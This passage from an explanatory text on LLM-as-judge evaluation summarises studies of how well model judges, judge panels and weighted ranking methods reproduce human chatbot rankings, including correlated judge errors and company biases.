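In *JuStRank*, by contrast, scoring answers separately usually ranked chatbots better than comparing answers did. The two results are compatible because an average over 500 prompts can reveal a difference between chatbots even if the judge gives them the same score on most prompts, whereas a developer choosing among answers to a single prompt can't average over prompts. The *JuStRank* comparisons also set every chatbot against a single old version of GPT-4 instead of against each other.

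According to the study, an overall correlation can still be appropriate for ranking chatbots. But if all the chatbots answer the same prompts, it is weak evidence even for ranking, because the prompt averages cancel out of every comparison. The developer needs to know whether the judge's scores track the remaining differences between responses to the same prompt.

### A preregistered change of judge

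Han and Kim tested directly whether a ranking survives a change of judge. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, the grading prompt and the analysis before collecting the main verdicts. They used 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on single-turn requests from April to July 2025, excluding ties. The votes covered nine chatbots in 33 pairings.

Five models from three companies judged the same answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. This cost about $157 in total. Han and Kim expected the judges to disagree with voters on many individual verdicts (a median kappa below 0.6) but to rank the chatbots much as voters did (a median τ above 0.8).

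The last two columns below cover the 23 pairings in which the human votes gave a statistically clear winner. They show how often each judge also found a clear winner, and how often that winner was the voters' choice.

| Judge | Kappa | Kendall's τ | Clear winners | Same as voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
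| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

Agreement on single verdicts was low, with a median kappa of 0.22. The rankings held up less well than Han and Kim had predicted, with a median τ of 0.67. Of the 36 pairs among the nine chatbots, Flash-Lite and Haiku each put two in the wrong order, Sonnet and Opus each put six, and Luna put 15. Leaving Luna out raises the median τ to 0.78, which is still below the threshold.

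The kappas understate how often the judges agreed with the voters, because the voters' ties were excluded and the judges' were not. Ties made up 12% to 22% of each judge's verdicts, and every one counted as a disagreement. If the votes were evenly split between left and right answers, the kappas imply that Flash-Lite matched the voter on about 70% of its non-tie verdicts, Sonnet on 64% and Luna on 54%.

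A judge that disagreed with nearly a third of individual voters could still pick the right chatbot in 22 of 23 pairings. But Sonnet, whose agreement with voters was about five points lower than Haiku's, put four more pairs in the wrong order. With only nine chatbots, the resulting difference in τ could be due to chance. Each judge's τ was within the range that random disagreement with voters could produce.

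The larger Claude models matched voters less well than the small, cheap Haiku, but their verdicts were not necessarily worse. Han and Kim suggest, but did not test, that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do.

### Repeating a conclusion with another company's judge

Han and Kim then tested whether a conclusion is more trustworthy when judges from two companies both reach it. They used only the three low-cost judges (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite) so that differences in model size would not be mistaken for differences between companies. They counted a conclusion if the single judge, or both judges in a pair, found a statistically clear winner.

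| Source of the conclusion | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Same as voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 (88%) |

Average precision, the share of conclusions that matched the voters', was 80% for single judges and 90% for pairs of judges. This 10-point gain was statistically significant, as Han and Kim had predicted, but all of it came from removing Luna's mistakes. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not raise precision, because both got the same pairing wrong.

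For any pair that included Luna, the filter also left 65% of the comparisons without a conclusion. Haiku alone would have given the right answer on 22 of the 23, but a developer without human votes wouldn't know to choose Haiku.

Larger samples did not correct a judge's disagreement with voters. Han and Kim repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons per pairing to find how many a judge needed to pick the voters' winner at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 on 22 of 23 pairings. Human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairings, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. But even with 100 comparisons, Sonnet fell short of 95% on six pairings, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. On these pairings, the judge either preferred the voters' loser or split its verdicts too evenly for 100 comparisons to identify the winner reliably.

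The three low-cost judges also tended to disagree with the voter on the same comparisons. All three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the 2,351 comparisons where each gave a decisive verdict, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. As with Arena's twelve judges, this could reflect either shared bias or voters with unusual tastes, because each comparison had only one voter. Voter noise probably explains a good part of it, since individual quirks average out within a pairing, and the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion across the 23 pairings.

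### Which companies' chatbots each judge favoured

Random disagreement can't explain the judges' preferences for particular companies. The table shows how many points higher or lower each judge scored a company's chatbots than voters did, with a tie worth half a win:

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
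| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

All five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba chatbots lower than voters did, so switching between these judges would not have revealed that bias. The largest preference was for another company's chatbots, with OpenAI's Luna strongly favouring Anthropic's.

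The company bias that the table suggests for Haiku and Flash-Lite may only be an exaggeration of the voters' ranking. Voters put the Google and OpenAI chatbots in the top four places and the Anthropic ones in the bottom three. A decisive judge that agreed with this order would exaggerate it by giving Google and OpenAI higher scores and Anthropic lower ones. Han and Kim's measure doesn't separate this effect from a real preference. Exaggeration can't explain why Opus, Sonnet and Luna favoured Anthropic, because that goes against the voters' order. Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

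Several features of the study limit what it can establish:

- Its reference was a single vote per comparison, which records one user's preference and may not reflect correctness.
- Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor results may come from this setting rather than from the model. The gain from using two judges depends entirely on Luna.
- The original plan had six judges. Han and Kim dropped an open-weight model after seeing the Anthropic judges' results, though they give a logistical reason for doing so.
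- All the judges used one prompt, written in English, while at least 37% of the comparisons were in other languages.

### The original case for panels

A developer can also combine several judges into a panel instead of using a second judge to confirm the first. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Cohere, first argued for this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel had three small models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They hoped that combining model families would reduce the effect of each judge's bias toward outputs from its own family.

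The three judges' scores on the Arena-Hard prompts were averaged, and the resulting ranking was compared with Chatbot Arena's. The judges were also tested on factual questions with reference answers, where trained annotators had decided whether each response was correct.

| Judge | Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena | Kappa, Natural Questions | Kappa, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.830 |
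| Command R | 0.676 | 0.734 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.722 | 0.749 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.778 | 0.763 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every measure here and cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo. It was also fairer across chatbots, because the gap between its accuracy scores and the human ones varied less from one chatbot to another. On multi-step questions, the standard deviation of that gap was 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

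Part of GPT-4's disadvantage came from the prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. The comparison with GPT-4 therefore supports using several cheap judges instead of one expensive one, but it gives less evidence on whether a panel beats its best member. Verga and colleagues tested only one panel and left the choice of members to later work.

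### How many independent judges a panel contains

A panel's value depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation φ, the average of *k* judges has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

The average of *n* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

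n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The statistician Leslie Kish developed this formula for surveys. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common label.

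The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent ones. Five judges would have been equivalent to 1.95. At this correlation, adding judges can't raise the effective number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best member was more accurate than the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% on one and 91.2% to 88.7% on the other. Kohli's model of independent voting, which allowed for each judge's error rates and for item difficulty, predicted that the panel would reach about 94% on the main task. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had voted independently, such errors would have been extremely rare.

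Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

These items are classification problems, not comparisons of chatbots. Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the nine judges were worth 1.99 and the best single judge again beat the panel, 95.5% to 92.7%.

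Nine independent votes is too high a standard for these panels, because people's errors are also correlated when some items are harder than others. Kohli estimated that ten people would equal 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three classification tasks. By the same formula, nine people would equal about 3.9 to 5.5. The models still fell well short of that, but a good part of the drop from nine votes to two comes from differences in item difficulty rather than from anything the models share.

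*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that the size of a panel matters less than how far its members' errors depend on each other. Its prediction for panels of similar judges assumes that some comparisons are more likely than others to fool every judge. The chance of a correct verdict then varies across comparisons according to a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where *p* is a judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between errors, and s = 1/ρ − 1. Here is the accuracy of a majority vote if each judge is right two-thirds of the time:

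| Number of judges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 70% |
| 9 | 86% | 73% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

With this modest correlation, an unlimited panel is barely better than three independent judges.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, expanded the panel to 32 judges on the same three classification tasks. By the same kind of error count, the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. The researchers also measured how well the panel reproduced how people's choices were split among the labels. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a good panel should divide its votes similarly. On this measure, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people, and adding more judges of the same kind would have improved the figure by only a few percent.

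Replacing strong judges that duplicate each other with weaker but more distinctive ones can slightly improve a panel. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the most accurate judges this way made the errors more varied and raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. However, finding these swaps required human labels.

The effective number describes errors on single items, so it doesn't directly measure how reliable a win rate is. A panel with highly correlated errors can still give an accurate win rate if half of those errors favour the candidate and half favour the baseline. Even with an effective number of five, the win rate would be too high if all the judges slightly favoured the candidate. A developer measuring a gain therefore needs to know whether the judges share a preference between the two chatbots. All five of Han and Kim's judges, for example, disfavoured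 Mistral and Alibaba.

### Weighting judges without human labels

A simple majority gives a poor judge the same vote as a good one. *Judge-aware ranking* estimates the judges' weights and the chatbots' scores together, using only the judges' verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that judge *k* prefers chatbot *i* to chatbot *j* becomes

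σ(γ_k × (s_i − s_j)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, s_i and s_j are the chatbots' scores, and γ_k measures how sharply the judge distinguishes between them. If the scores differ by 1, a judge with a γ of 3 picks the higher-scored chatbot 95% of the time, a judge with a γ of 1 does so 73% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.05 is close to tossing a coin.

The program chooses the scores and weights that make all the verdicts most probable. A judge whose verdicts agree with the estimated ranking gets a high γ and more influence over the scores. When two chatbots are evenly matched, the information in a verdict grows with the square of γ, so a verdict from a judge with a γ of 2 carries four times as much information as one from a judge with a γ of 1.

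In one test, ten language models judged comparisons of 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena's early data. The weighted ranking correlated at 0.9955 with the human ranking, equivalent to swapping three pairs of neighbouring chatbots, while the unweighted ranking correlated at 0.9699. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, so ranking them was fairly easy even without weighting.

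In another test, six weak judges and two strong ones compared newer chatbots. Weighting raised the rank correlation with the reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference came from applying the same weighted method to more judges and comparisons, so the test shows that the method can recover its own full result from less data. It does not show whether people would agree with that ranking.

Without human labels, the method needs several assumptions. One is that each judge tends to prefer the better chatbot, which Xu and colleagues impose by requiring every γ to be positive. Otherwise, a ranking and its exact reverse would fit the verdicts equally well, since reversing every score and making every γ negative gives the same probabilities.

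They also assume that, once the chatbots' scores and the judge's γ are known, the judges' errors are independent. Kohli's results suggest that this is often false. Suppose eight of ten judges reward long answers and two share people's preferences. The scores that best fit the verdicts will mostly follow the eight, and the other two will get low weights. The researchers say that γ measures how well a judge distinguishes chatbots along the ranking the method has learned, not correctness.

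A single γ also can't represent a judge that is good at code and poor at poetry, or one that favours a particular company. In Han and Kim's study, Luna's strong preference for Anthropic's chatbots could only appear as a low γ, a change in the scores, or both. Correction methods that use a calibration set can separate these problems with human labels.

### What agreement between judges can show

When two judges tend to make the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose each judge picks the better chatbot in 80% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and their shared conclusions are right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree 84% of the time, but their shared conclusions are right only 86% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time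 and are right 80% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

If two judges agree on 84% of conclusions, that figure doesn't measure their accuracy. Agreement can rule out an explanation that applies to only one of the judges. If a candidate trained on GPT-4's answers also wins under a judge that had no part in its training, preference leakage from GPT-4 is less likely to explain the whole win. But both judges may still overrate the style the candidate learned.

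Disagreement is easier to interpret. If two judges each find a clear winner and the winners differ, at least one judge doesn't match people's preferences, and the developer needs human votes to find out which. The agreement rates implied by Han and Kim's results suggest that 100 to 200 votes would usually be enough to show whether Haiku or Luna matches people better. Choosing between Haiku and Sonnet could take on the order of 1,000 votes, even though those two judges ranked the nine chatbots noticeably differently.
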